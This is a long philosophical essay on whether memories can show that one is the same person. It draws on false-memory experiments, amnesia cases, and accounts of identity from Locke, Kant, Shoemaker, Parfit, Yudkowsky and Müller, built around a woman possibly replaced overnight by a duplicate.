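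Steve Ramirez and his colleagues used genetically altered mice and a virus that made certain brain cells sensitive to light if they were active during a chosen period. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) review the method in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, and *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* also describes it. In an earlier experiment, the laboratory had labelled the cells that were active while a mouse learned to fear a cage. Shining light on those cells later was enough to make the mouse freeze.

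To create a false memory, researchers put a mouse in a harmless cage, A, and labelled the cells that were active there. They then moved it to cage B and gave it shocks while using light to reactivate the cells from cage A. The mouse came to connect cage A with the shocks, although it had never been shocked there. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports a later experiment in which researchers labelled the cells active in one cage when mice were 17 days old and reactivated them at 63 days, again during shocks in a different cage. The adult mice then froze in the cage they had visited as infants.

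In one version of the recent-creation hypothesis, a maker gives a brain apparent memories of things that never happened, and these researchers did a little of that. Their results support the claim that an apparent memory depends on the present state of the brain, whatever really happened. But they made the false memory by joining two things the mouse had really experienced, a visit to cage A and shocks, rather than writing one from nothing. They also infer the memory from the mouse's freezing, so nobody knows whether it has anything like the woman's vivid sense of having been there. Creating her memories of a whole Monday, with the rice, the quarrel and the order in which they came, would take far more.

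### Awake for the first time

The experiments so far concern minds that seem to remember too much, but the case of the English musician Clive Wearing involves memory loss. In March 1985 an infection damaged the parts of his brain that deal with memory, leaving him with a memory span of only seconds and hardly any memories of his earlier life. In *The Abyss*, Sacks (2007) describes Wearing's constant feeling that he had just become conscious.

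At 2.10 one afternoon Wearing wrote in his diary that he was properly awake, at 2.14 that he was finally awake and at 2.35 that he was completely awake. In another entry he wrote, "I awoke for the first time, despite my previous claims". He then crossed that entry out too and wrote a new one. Within months he had filled hundreds of almost identical pages.

Wearing's wife once found him holding a chocolate in one palm and repeatedly covering it with his other hand. He could feel that it hadn't moved, but each time he lifted his hand he believed he saw a brand new chocolate, and he wanted to know how "they" did it. An ordinary person would have recognised it as the same chocolate, partly from memory and partly because chocolates seldom vanish and get replaced. Without the memory, Wearing found it easier to believe that the chocolate had been swapped, though nobody had touched it but him.

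Memory loss alone does not account for Wearing's conviction that he had just woken. Sacks points out that other people with severe amnesia infer that they must have been doing something from clues such as an empty coffee cup, the look on someone's face when they repeat themselves, or a diary entry in their own handwriting. Wearing had the same evidence and rejected it. Sacks thought that Wearing's experiences vanished too quickly for him to reason about them. The title of a later paper (Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur, 2008) lists three possible explanations: a delusion, impaired consciousness or a way of coping.

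Wearing was 46 when he fell ill, so his feeling of having just begun was wrong. The feeling of having a long past could be wrong too. A woman who came into being a minute ago with a full set of apparent memories would have no sense of waking for the first time. If she saw a diary in handwriting she recognised as her own, she would sensibly conclude that she had been conscious when the entries were written. Wearing refused to draw that conclusion about his own diary, but she would be wrong to draw it about hers.

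### How the experimenters knew

All these studies depend on somebody knowing what really happened. Murphy and colleagues asked relatives whether the child had ever got lost, and required them to be reasonably confident. The choice-blindness researchers knew which photograph the participant had chosen first. The neuroscientists knew which cage had the electric floor, and Wearing's wife knew that he had been awake all afternoon. All these people relied on their own memories and notes, as Sid the psychologist did when he tested people on pairs of words.

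Much of the argument over the Irish study is about how accurate the relatives' accounts were. If they were right, the participants who described getting lost in a shopping centre had false memories, but if some relatives had forgotten, some of those memories may have been true. Both sides compared interview transcripts, because asking how the memories felt couldn't settle the question. They trusted that the interviews had taken place and that the transcripts were accurate.

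So a sceptic cannot use this research to argue that all memories and records might be false together. The claim that a memory of getting lost is false is only as well supported as the relative's testimony and the researchers' files. If the woman stops trusting records in general, she has no reason to believe that Loftus and Pickrell ever ran an experiment. She can still say that a wholly false past is possible, as she could before reading any psychology, but the experiments give no estimate of how likely it is. The 35 per cent is the proportion of people whom the researchers judged to have a false memory of one invented event after weeks of encouragement, and it does not show that 35 per cent of ordinary memories are false.

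The research is more relevant to her first doubt, that she might have dreamt the quarrel. If her sister had spent the past few weeks describing the quarrel and pressing her for details, she would have good reason to wonder whether she really remembered it. The diary would then be a good check, if she had written the entry before her sister started talking about the quarrel.

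## Thought experiments: what a replaced mind would notice

Even if the diary convinces the woman that someone quarrelled with her brother on Monday, she can still ask whether it was her. The entry begins with "I", but if she was replaced during the night, the person who wrote it may not be the person reading it. Nobody has ever replaced a human being with an exact duplicate, so the evidence comes from imagined cases, which philosophers were already describing more than three hundred years ago.

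### Locke and the goodness of God

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke separated being the same person from being the same *substance*, the underlying thing that does the thinking, such as a soul. He defined a person as a thinking being that can regard itself as the same thinking thing at different times. Someone is the same person as a person in the past because she is conscious of that person's actions as her own. Locke thought that a change of substance matters no more to the person than a change of clothes. If a prince's soul, with all his memories, moved into the body of a cobbler whose own soul had just left, the result would be the same person as the prince, although everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

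Locke then asked whether one thinking substance could pass its consciousness of past actions to another. When we remember an action, the action is over and we have only a present representation of it. He could find nothing in the nature of things to stop a mind from representing an action as its own when another agent did it or nobody did. Dreams already present things that never happened as real. He concluded that until we understand thinking substances better, our only assurance against this is "the goodness of God", who would not let one creature suffer for another's actions through such a "fatal error".

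This assurance covers only cases where somebody's happiness or misery is at stake, so it may not extend to a memory of burnt rice. It also fits badly with the rest of Locke's theory. If being conscious of a crime as one's own makes one the criminal, a soul that receives this consciousness makes no error for God to prevent. Locke came close to accepting this a few lines later, when he said that two substances may make one person if the same consciousness can move between them.

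Perhaps Locke was separating cases where the consciousness really moves, and the person goes with it, from cases where a mind merely acquires a false impression of having done something. But the woman could not tell from her memory which had happened to her, and Locke himself says that a self cannot be sure that its substance has stayed the same.

### Leibniz and the second Earth

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote his reply, the *New Essays*, in 1704. He distinguished a person's real identity, which is the identity of her soul, from her apparent identity, which is how things seem to her and to other people. He held that in the order of things apparent identity presupposes real identity, although God's absolute power might be able to separate them (quoted in Heo and Rickless, 2025, *Is Leibniz's Theory of 'I' Coherent?*). His reason was that an inner and immediate perception cannot naturally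 deceive (quoted in the original French in Gutiérrez-García and Sánchez-Rodríguez, 2026, *La identidad personal en los Nouveaux Essais*).

Leibniz made this claim about each step from one moment to the next during which a person has some awareness of herself. It may reassure the woman about the last few seconds, but not about a swap made while she was in a deep sleep and had no such awareness. For those gaps, Leibniz relied on perceptions too faint to notice, which stay with the soul they belong to. If God moved a consciousness to another soul, these perceptions would preserve the truth about which soul was which. People would have to treat the new soul as the same for moral purposes, but Leibniz thought God would have no reason to disrupt nature in this way. The woman can't use the faint perceptions as evidence because she can't notice them, so Leibniz, like Locke, ends up depending on what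 a reasonable God would do.

Leibniz also imagined a distant globe that nobody could tell from ours, where each inhabitant exactly matches one of us. God could exchange the minds on the two globes without anyone noticing. If consciousness alone makes a person, Leibniz argued, we could call each matching pair a single person in two places, which he thought obviously absurd. He added that the globes could not naturally stay alike forever, because two things always differ somewhere inside and the difference eventually shows. But even then, an exchanged person would have no reason to be surprised, because they would not have their counterpart beside them for comparison.

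Commentators disagree about how much Leibniz conceded to Locke. Margaret Wilson accused him of inconsistency for holding that I am a particular soul while also seeming to hold that I could continue without that soul. Gutiérrez-García and Sánchez-Rodríguez think he made the concession only for the sake of argument. Heo and Rickless offer two ways to make him consistent, one of which is to say that "I" sometimes refers to a soul and sometimes to a person. If that is right, a woman with a new soul who says "I burnt the rice" says something true about the person and false about the soul.

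### A row of elastic balls

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant examined an argument by philosophers who hoped to learn about the soul just by reflecting on the thought "I think":

1. Whatever is conscious of its own numerical identity at different times is a person.
2. The soul is conscious of its own numerical identity at different times.
3. So the soul is a person.

Kant thought these philosophers mistook a fact about how our thoughts are connected for the discovery of a lasting thing. He explained the mistake in a footnote about elastic balls. When a moving ball strikes a similar one head-on, it passes on its whole motion. Kant asked readers to imagine substances that pass on their thoughts in the same way, together with the consciousness of them. The first gives its state to the second, the second gives the third both that state and its own, and so on. The last would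 be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, but it would not have been "one and the same person in all these states".

Suppose the woman gets a new soul every midnight. Monday's soul burns the rice and passes its memories to Tuesday's soul, which reads the diary and passes on its memories of both days. By Sunday, the seventh soul remembers the whole week as its own, although it has existed only since midnight, and the woman hasn't noticed any of the replacements.

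Kant concluded that the unity of self-consciousness does not prove that one thing has lasted throughout. We cannot help judging that we have been the same for as long as we have been conscious, since we count as our own only what we are conscious of. The woman can check whether the mug on her shelf is the same one as last week by watching it while other things about it change, but to check whether she is the same, she has only the thought "I" to compare with itself. Kant remarked that she can give only "tautological answers", which assume what she was trying to find out. He did not deny that there is a lasting soul, and he thought we could keep the idea of a person for practical purposes.

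The example shows that the idea of a complete handover is not contradictory, but it doesn't show that thoughts can actually pass from one thing to another as motion does. A sceptic doesn't need them to, as long as the next soul comes to have thoughts exactly like the previous one's.

Locke would have said that the seven souls make up one person, while Kant said that the last was not the same person throughout. The woman would experience Sunday in exactly the same way whichever of them was right, so she can't settle the disagreement from memory.

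### Remembering what somebody else did

Some philosophers thought that memory offers more protection than this. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, begins by distinguishing memories of what another person did from memories of what one did oneself. If the woman says from memory "my brother shouted", she may remember the shouting perfectly and still be wrong, because the shouter was someone who sounded just like him. If she says "I shouted", she may be misremembering, but if she remembers the shouting accurately, it seems she can't be wrong about who shouted. Shoemaker calls this immunity to "error through misidentification".

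The immunity has limits even in ordinary life. If she says "I blushed" because she remembers a blushing face in a mirror, the face may have been her double's. The immunity holds where she could not have made such a mistake at the time. While she was shouting, she could not have known from the inside that someone was shouting and wondered whether it was her, and her memory of shouting from the inside is immune to the same mistake.

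If this protection were unconditional, an accurate memory of the quarrel would show that she had been in it. But the protection may come only from how we use the word "remember", since we don't normally say that a person remembers an event unless she experienced it. To test this, Shoemaker defined *quasi-memory*, which is like memory except that the past experience may have been somebody else's. In the version relevant here, an apparent memory is a quasi-memory if someone's past experience caused it in the right way. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the experience was one's own.

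Quasi-memory does not give the same protection. When the hospital copies the woman and keeps the original, both women quasi-remember burning the rice "from the inside", as the person holding the pan, but at most one of them burnt it. The other's quasi-memory may be right about the smell, the smoke and the time on the clock, and wrong only about who was there.

This differs from ordinary mistaken identity because nobody mixed up two women on Monday, and the duplicate did not identify herself by the hair or clothes of the cook she remembers. Shoemaker argues that someone can quasi-remember an action from the inside without having done it only if the causal chain between the action and the quasi-memory has branched. When the woman asks "Was it me?", she is in effect asking whether more than one person has inherited her memories, and no memory contains that information.

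As far as anyone knows, such chains never branch, so Shoemaker says that our memories are immune to this error in practice. The woman therefore has good reason, on an ordinary Tuesday, to believe the quarrel was hers. A single swap in her bedroom would not undermine this reason, because her general knowledge of how people come by their memories would still be correct, even though she would have drawn a false conclusion from it in this exceptional case.

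### Can a memory change owners?

The idea of quasi-memory assumes that we can take away a memory's owner and keep everything else. Shoemaker tested how far this is possible by dropping the causal requirement, so that a quasi-memory only had to match an experience that somebody once had. Such quasi-memories would be a very poor source of information. If the woman quasi-remembered a kitchen like hers, she could not conclude that it was hers, because an exact copy might exist elsewhere in the universe. She could not even trust a short sequence of events. If she quasi-remembered a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the middle and then from the middle to the bottom, the two parts might match the experiences of two people who saw different stones on different hills.

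Ordinary memory avoids these problems because each of us has followed a single path through the world and can remember only what happened along it. If we require a memory to have the right sort of cause, we recover much of what was lost, because a continuous chain of causes connects the memory to a particular kitchen. So perhaps someone could remember an experience that another person had, but that experience would still have to be what caused the memory.

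One might also object that a memory's content depends on the rest of its owner's life. Shoemaker imagines that people store memories in their blood, so that a patient who receives a transfusion acquires a few of the donor's. Suppose a stranger acquires the woman's memory of the quarrel this way. She recognised her brother's voice and was hurt by a remark about their mother, but the stranger has no brother and never met their mother. If he acquires only the impression of a raised voice and some anger, he does not have her memory, and if he also becomes convinced that the voice is his brother's, he has a delusion.

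The objection seems right about a single memory in a stranger's mind, but it would not help anyone detect a swap. A duplicate receives the brother's voice, the family history and the quarrel together, so nothing is out of place. Kant's substances also pass on everything at once. Shoemaker compares the blood donor's contribution to a tributary flowing into a river, and says that if a tributary supplied more of someone's memories than her own past did, it would be the main stream. In a swap, all the duplicate's memories come from the original woman, so she seems more like that woman than like a stranger with borrowed memories. That makes it hard to say exactly what she is wrong about.

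### The morning after a swap

Suppose that at three on Tuesday morning two men carried the sleeping woman out to a van and put an exact duplicate, built from new materials, in her bed. They left the diary, the pan and everything else alone. The duplicate wakes with many beliefs about the past and about herself. Some are still true, some are now false, and philosophers would disagree about the rest:

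| What she believes on waking | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody burnt rice in this pan on Monday | True | The history of the pan |
| My memory of the rice comes from a real experience of burning it | True | The history of the copying |
| I know how to swim | True | What she can do now |
| This body went to bed at eleven | False | The body is a few hours old at most |
| A bread knife once cut this thumb | False | The copyist made the thumb with its scar |
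| Nothing unusual happened during the night | False | The men and the van |
| I burnt the rice | Disputed | What makes someone the same person |
| I wrote this diary entry | Disputed | What makes someone the same person |
| I learnt to swim when I was six | Disputed | What makes someone the same person |

The facts about what happened to the pan, the thumb and the bed settle the first six rows but not the last three, because people can agree on all those facts and still disagree about who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* similarly distinguishes the evidence that someone is a particular person from what being that person consists in. A court may rightly convict a man because his fingerprints match, but having the same fingerprints is not what makes him the man who did it. Apparent memories might also be evidence in this way, very reliable in ordinary life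 but misleading after a swap.

The disputed beliefs are false if a person continues only as long as her body or living organism does, but they may be true if she continues by passing on her memories and other mental features. On Shoemaker's account, their truth depends on whether copying is the right kind of cause and on what happened to the woman in the van. If she wakes up somewhere else, the chain of mental features has branched, so the duplicate did not burn the rice. If the men killed her, the duplicate may have burnt it. Some philosophers deny that there is an informative rule for deciding such cases.

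Before anyone resolves this, the duplicate must decide whether to ring her brother and apologise. Shoemaker discusses people who split in two like amoebas. He finds it incredible that someone who remembered a cruel action from the inside would lose all tendency to feel remorse on learning that another person remembered it too. The duplicate's remorse seems just as reasonable. Her brother is still upset, and she remembers what she would be apologising for better than anyone else in the house does.

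### The neighbour at the window

Suppose a neighbour saw the swap from across the road. He knows that the woman in the bed this morning was not there at midnight. She does not know this and could not discover it by searching her memory. So an outside observer knows at least one fact about the swap that the replacement does not.

Kant also brought in an outside observer, who grants that the same "I" accompanies all my thoughts but does not infer from this that I am a permanent thing. Vidal (2004), in *Sobre el tercer paralogismo*, describes a dispute about this observer's role. Jonathan Bennett thought the observer could correct a particular mistake, for instance by telling the woman that she only quasi-remembers the rice. P. F. Strawson thought Kant had in mind the general mistake of confusing the constant "I" in one's thoughts with knowledge of a lasting soul, which we are all liable to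 make about ourselves but nobody makes about us from outside.

Strawson's reading fits the text better, because Kant is discussing the single judgement that we have been the same all along, not separate memories of what we did. Kant's observer therefore doesn't need to have witnessed anything, unlike the neighbour, who can help only because the men replaced a body. If the woman had kept her old body and got a new soul at midnight, he could have watched her all night without seeing the change.

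Bennett also pointed out that any evidence an observer uses is equally available to the person he is observing. If the neighbour filmed the men, he can show the duplicate the film, which gives her the information she lacked on waking. She will then know as much about the swap as he does. She will still remember the rice from the inside, much as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, but she can stop treating that memory as proof that she was there.

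The neighbour's film does not show whether she burnt the rice. If his wife watched it with him and believes that people go wherever their memories go, they could agree about everything that happened that night and still disagree about that. On Shoemaker's account, the neighbour would also have to follow the van to find out.

Leibniz imagined a man at the Last Judgement who believes that he was wicked. Every other creature in a position to judge believes it too, but God knows that he was not. Leibniz thought that God could not justly condemn the man, and that the others should conclude that they were mistaken. So he did not think that what a person did depends on what he or those around him believe, even if they all agree. He also held that in reality some created mind always knows the truth or could find it out, though he gave the woman no way of contacting one.

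The neighbour also relies on his memory, and someone might have swapped him at four o'clock. Even then, his duplicate would quasi-remember seeing two men carry a woman to a van, and he would be right that they did, because that belief does not depend on who was at the window. He would be wrong about this only if the whole street had come into being at dawn.

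## Defining sameness by indistinguishability

Some people would watch the neighbour's film and still deny that anyone had replaced the woman. The woman in the bed has all the old memories and habits, and nothing she could ever notice would reveal the change. So they would say that she is the same woman and that she burned the rice.

Rob Bensinger, who writes about the dangers of AI, holds a blunt version of this view. *A Perfect Resurrection*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes him as saying that someone who grew up using teleporters would find them no stranger than doorways, and would roll her eyes at a philosopher who suggested that each trip killed her and created somebody new. In *When Is a Mind Me?* he argues that something that makes no difference to any of his past, present or future brain states can't determine whether he is alive or dead.

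The writer Holden Karnofsky started from a similar thought and reached the opposite conclusion. In *What Counts as Death* he recalls staring at an object and wondering whether this moment of him was the only one that had ever existed, and how he would know if it weren't. The idea used to frighten him, but eventually he began answering yes and stopped minding. On this view, which he calls "constant replacement", the woman is a new person every moment, whether or not there is a van. Bensinger and Karnofsky agree about what she would notice, so to decide whether she has been replaced, we also need an account of what makes someone the same person.

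### Four accounts of who wakes up

According to the *memory criterion*, a woman today is the same person as any past person whose experience she can now remember. Philosophers often attribute this view to Locke, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is uncertain whether he held it.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) relies on *psychological continuity*, which also includes intentions, beliefs and character and can run through a chain of overlapping stages. His best-known case is teletransportation. A scanner on Earth destroys a man's brain and body while recording the state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars by radio. Three minutes later, a machine there builds an exact replica out of new matter, who remembers stepping into the scanner. Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival. He called the question of whether the replica was the same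 man "empty", because someone who knew what had happened to the body and the mental life would already know everything. Parfit would therefore tell the duplicate that being the original hardly matters, which does not imply that the duplicate is the original.

Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) identifies the earlier woman with whoever now continues her most closely, provided that this person is close enough, has no equal rival and got her features from the earlier woman.

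On the *pattern view*, a person is an arrangement of matter, and it makes no difference which matter it is. The table shows how the four accounts apply to the duplicate in the bed. Here, a memory is assumed to come from the remembered experience, and psychological continuity to require a similar causal link and no branching.

| Did the woman in the bed burn the rice? | The men killed the original | The original is awake in the van | Lightning made the duplicate by chance |
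|---|---|---|---|
| Memory criterion | Yes | Yes, and so did the woman in the van | No |
| Psychological continuity | Yes | No | No |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if she is close enough | No, the woman in the van is closer | No |
| Pattern view | Yes | Yes, both are originals | Depends on whether a pattern needs the right cause |

The woman in the bed would have the same thoughts in all three columns. On most of these accounts, whether she burnt the rice depends on something she can't detect, such as whether somebody is awake in a van. Only the pattern view, with no condition about causes, supports the claim that an undetectable swap doesn't replace anyone.

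### No particular atoms

In *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses quantum physics to argue for the pattern view. In quantum mechanics, swapping two helium atoms in a balloon leaves the arrangement the same, because atoms of one kind have no individual identity. The swap does not create a new arrangement that happens to look like the old one, as we would imagine.

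This has consequences that physicists can measure. Suppose two helium atoms can each be in either of two states, and every distinct arrangement is equally likely. There are three arrangements: both atoms in the first state, both in the second, or one in each. We would therefore find one atom in each state a third of the time. If the atoms were individuals, swapping them when they were in different states would produce a fourth arrangement, and we would find one in each state half the time.

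If so, having the original atoms can't be what makes someone the original. In *Timeless Identity* (2008), Yudkowsky uses this against a common objection to teletransportation. If the scanner leaves the man on Earth unharmed, people usually say he is the original and the man on Mars is a copy. Yudkowsky says there are "two originals". Parfit had also imagined scientists replacing 1, 50 or 99 per cent of a man's cells with exact duplicates, and he thought that in some such cases there was no answer to whether the man survived. Yudkowsky thinks nothing has happened to the man and he survives.

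Yudkowsky has another argument that doesn't need quantum physics. He imagines a "Soul Swap World", rather like Kant's row of elastic balls, in which everyone's consciousness jumps to a random brain every five minutes. Nothing physical changes, so nobody mentions it. But something causes people to say that their consciousness continues through time, and that cause must be able to move their lips. If their words refer to that cause, a swap that leaves every physical cause unchanged hasn't swapped it. He concludes that if a person notices no change, there probably wasn't one.

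This is a good reply to someone who worries about exchanging souls at midnight, but it is less effective in the case of the two men, because they changed something physical. Exchanging two helium atoms leaves the world exactly as it was, but after the men acted, there was a second woman in a van, or a corpse. Bodies are also large enough to follow across a road, even if nobody can label their atoms. Yudkowsky has refuted one account of what makes someone the original, but being the original might still mean having a body with a continuous path through the world.

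His own account can't require an exact match either, because a brain never repeats its state. He says the pattern of connections between brain cells stays "almost the same" from one moment to the next. He even thinks freezing a dead woman's brain and repairing it fifty years later could change her less than a night's sleep does. But allowing small differences creates a logical problem.

### One changed memory

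Suppose A is the woman who went to bed. B is exactly like A except that she remembers the pan's metal handle as wooden. C makes the same mistake and also remembers that her brother rang her, when she rang him. Their sister questions them in pairs. She overlooks one discrepancy but notices two, so she can't tell A from B, or B from C, but she can tell A from C.

Numerical identity is *transitive*, which means that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. If failing to tell two people apart made them one person, A would be C, even though the sister can tell A from C. So being the same person can't consist in being indistinguishable in this sense.

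The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made a similar objection to the memory criterion in 1785. In his example, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory criterion, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

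Requiring exact likeness would make sameness transitive, but the woman would then cease to exist as soon as she formed another memory, which is Karnofsky's constant replacement again.

Or we could count two minds as the same person if a chain of small changes connects them. The general is then the boy, because the officer connects them. But A and C are also the same person, because B connects them, and a longer chain could run from the woman to her brother by changing one memory at a time. Parfit discussed a similar series that ends with Greta Garbo. To avoid making everybody the same person, we have to count only changes that actually followed one another in a connected history. The woman's identity would then depend on a history she can't inspect from inside.

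In the 1980s, Timothy Williamson developed a general way to replace a relation that isn't transitive with the nearest one that is. De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, explain his two methods and propose a third. One of Williamson's methods adds matches until the relation is transitive. This always has exactly one result, which in the case of the three women is that they are all one person. His other method removes as few matches as possible, and it may have several equally good results. B could be grouped with A, leaving C on her own, or with C, leaving A on her own.

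De Clercq and Horsten's method allows both adding and removing matching pairs. They illustrate it with five objects, a to e, which we can take to be five minds. Six of the ten possible pairs match: a and c, a and d, b and c, b and d, c and d, and d and e.

| Method | One possible result | Pairs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only add matches | All five are one person | 4 |
| Only remove matches | b, c and d are one person, and a and e are two others | 3 |
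| Add and remove | a, b, c and d are one person, and e is another | 2 |

The mixed method changes the fewest of our original judgements here. De Clercq and Horsten offer it as a general tool and don't claim to solve any particular philosophical problem with it.

All three methods give consistent answers, but the answer about two people can depend on who else is in the collection. If only A and B exist, they match and count as one person. If C also exists and we only remove matches, B may be grouped with C instead. It is hard to believe that whether B burnt the rice could depend on whether C exists, or on which of two equally good groupings we choose.

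In *Logics of Phenomenal Character*, Williamson (1990) asks what it is for two experiences to feel the same, and finds a similar surplus, since more than one relation satisfies his conditions. He also holds that being unable to tell two things apart does more to stop us learning that they are distinct than to help us learn that they are identical. The woman seems to be in this position. She can't discover that the men replaced her because she would notice nothing, but noticing nothing gives her no evidence that they didn't.

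### Two at once

Exact likeness also causes trouble when both women are alive. Musser (2022) recalls in *The Quantum Identity Crisis* that Reid saw that if consciousness could be copied, "two or twenty intelligent beings" might claim to be the same person. In the 1950s Bernard Williams described a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. If this were enough for Charles to be Fawkes, his brother Robert would also be Fawkes if he woke up the same way on the same day. They can't both be Fawkes, because then they would be one person, and Charles can sit down while Robert stands.

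A defender of the pattern view can say that the two men are the same person in the way that two copies of *Hamlet* are the same play. This is consistent, and it fits Yudkowsky's remark about two originals. But tearing a page out of one copy doesn't damage the other. A woman who asks whether she was in the kitchen on Monday is asking about one copy, so telling her that she has the same pattern as the woman who was there doesn't answer her question.

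Others say that psychological continuity makes someone the same person only if there is no branching. Pruss (2006) tests this with an imaginary machine in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, a draft he did not find entirely convincing. Two people, here called Anna and Beth, live on different planets and happen to have exactly similar brains. The machine reads both brains one bit at a time, destroying them as it goes, and writes the result into a third brain. If Anna's and Beth's bits agree, it writes that bit. If they differ, it opens a sealed envelope that specifies whose bit to use.

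If the name in the envelope is "Anna", the machine is a device for copying Anna, so Anna should wake up, and if the name is "Beth", Beth should. But the two brains agree on every bit, so the machine never opens the envelope. Who survives would then depend on a piece of paper that has no effect on anything, which Pruss finds absurd.

One might answer that both brains helped to produce the third, so the women have merged and neither survives. Pruss replies that if the envelope said "Anna" and Beth's brain had been very slightly different, Anna would have survived. It would be odd if she died because the brains matched exactly, when the finished brain would be the same either way. A defender of the pattern view could say that Anna and Beth were one person all along, but few people would accept this about two women who have never been on the same planet.

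In 1952 Max Black gave a simpler example, a universe containing nothing but two iron spheres that are exactly alike. Any description that fits one also fits the other, even "some distance away from an iron sphere". There still seem to be two of them, so exact likeness doesn't guarantee numerical identity. Ian Hacking objected in 1975 that the same description would fit a single sphere in a space so curved that a straight path away from the sphere leads back to it.

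Even if Hacking is right, his objection doesn't help the pattern view with the woman and her duplicate, because they are not exactly alike. One is in a van and has lived for forty years, and the other is in bed and is a few hours old. They are alike only in what a mind can notice from inside. To conclude that they are one person, we would have to assume that nothing else counts, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

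### A pattern without a place

The physicist Markus Müller avoids asking which copy is the original by denying that a person is any of her copies. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and restart him in a computer. He asks his doctor whether he will wake up there. The doctor laughs and says that there is a human being now and will be a simulation later, and that there is nothing else to know. Müller disagrees. He thinks the patient's question has an answer, although nobody could settle it from outside, because the simulated man would say that he had woken up even if the patient had died and left a duplicate with false memories.

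In July 2026 he set out his theory with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who rejects it. *Realism about the external world* is an *adversarial collaboration*, a paper that opponents write together to avoid misunderstanding each other. The theory, *algorithmic idealism*, has two postulates:

1. At any moment a person is a *self state*, an abstract pattern that includes her experiences and her unconscious memories. This pattern determines everything there is to say about her at that moment.
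2. A person in self state x will next be in another self state, y. Which one it is will be a matter of chance, and the probability is the one that an ideal method of prediction would give.

A brain represents a self state, but the person is not the brain. McQueen and Müller compare this to the number five, which is neither the fingers on your left hand nor the fingers on your right. On this theory, asking whether one is an ordinary person or a Boltzmann brain is the same kind of mistake, so Elga's principle of dividing one's credence equally among duplicates does not apply.

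In Müller's preliminary version, the *bit model*, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds a digit. Suppose the present state is 01010101. The next state is either 010101010 or 010101011, and the one that shorter computer programs can produce is more probable. A program that repeats "01" forever will add a 0. A program that adds a 1 must also include an instruction to break the pattern after eight digits, so it will be longer.

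To turn length into probability, imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and one of 16 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁶. If those were the lengths of the only two programs that fit x, the probability of a 0 would be:

P(0 | x) = 2⁻¹⁰ / (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁶) = 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent

The lengths are invented. The full definition adds up the contributions of all programs, which no computer can do exactly. The result also depends on the machine that runs the programs, so Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every suitable machine. In practice, these are predictions about long strings.

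He proves that if someone's experience follows these probabilities, it may settle into the regularities of a world with computable laws. The probability of this is at least 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the experiences such a world would give her, so simpler worlds are more likely. The kitchen is then a very good summary of what the woman will experience, but she is not fundamentally in it.

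She can still ask whether her next experience will be an ordinary one or a sudden burst of heat and chaos. Müller calculates that an ordinary experience is far more probable because her self state is full of orderly memories, and that this holds however many Boltzmann brains share that state. He disagrees with Carroll and concludes that cosmologists can't reject a theory just because it predicts too many of these brains.

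Musser finds it hard to deny that there is an external world, and suggests treating Müller's method only as the best way to reason about that world. This view is easier to believe, but it makes the woman a particular body again, so she could ask which one she is. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the theory as an active research programme, not a settled solution.

### What are the chances about?

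McQueen's main objection is that it is unclear what P(y | x) is a probability of. Saying that you will probably pass from x to y seems to require a "you" that is first in x and then in y. McQueen takes two theories of the self from Parfit and argues that Müller can use neither.

According to the *Ego Theory*, a self is a separate thing that jumps from one state to the next, as a soul might move between bodies. Suppose you are talking to a close relative whose self makes an unlikely jump into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain. Your relative goes on talking, but it is no longer clear who, if anyone, is there. Or suppose surgeons put the two halves of a patient's brain into different bodies. The self has about a 50 per cent chance of jumping into each body. It enters one and leaves the other empty, though nobody could tell which.

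On the *Bundle Theory*, a self is just a series of states that belong together. McQueen argues that Parfit's states belong together because of how they are connected in the physical world, whereas Müller's strings have no place or time. A woman reading a page could next read another sentence, go back to the previous one or throw the page away, and a string exists for each of these. If we said that only the most probable string continued her, nothing improbable could happen to anyone, and we couldn't say which string continued her if two were equally probable.

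Müller replies that his theory needs no self beyond the states. Suppose a machine duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and keeps doubling until, after ten rounds, 1,024 people remember having been her. The Ego Theory implies that 1,023 of them are empty shells, while Müller holds that all of them are conscious. He thinks Alice can't work out what to expect from the Bundle Theory, but P(y | x) gives her a probability for each outcome. Some of the 1,024 will have such untypical experiences that they reject his theory. Müller compares them to lottery winners who can't believe that winning is unlikely. He adds that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

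The comparison with quantum physics is weak because physicists can repeat an experiment thousands of times and publish the results, and nobody can do this with Müller's private probabilities. He agrees that he needs to explain them better. The lottery is not much like Alice's case either, because one ticket wins and the others lose, but all 1,024 people wake up remembering Alice's life. It is hard to see what would make it true that she became one of them and not another, and Müller says that no fact in the world does.

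### What the woman can't see in herself

McQueen also doubts the result about Boltzmann brains. Müller had described an insect crawling towards the edge of a table. Its self state might contain enough information from its nervous system to make a fall predictable, even if the insect was unaware of the edge. McQueen argues that a Boltzmann brain's self state might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, perhaps in the outer layers of the cortex. The brain's disintegration would then be predictable, and its probability would not be low. Müller could define self states to exclude these traces, but McQueen thinks this would be adjusting the definition to get the desired answer.

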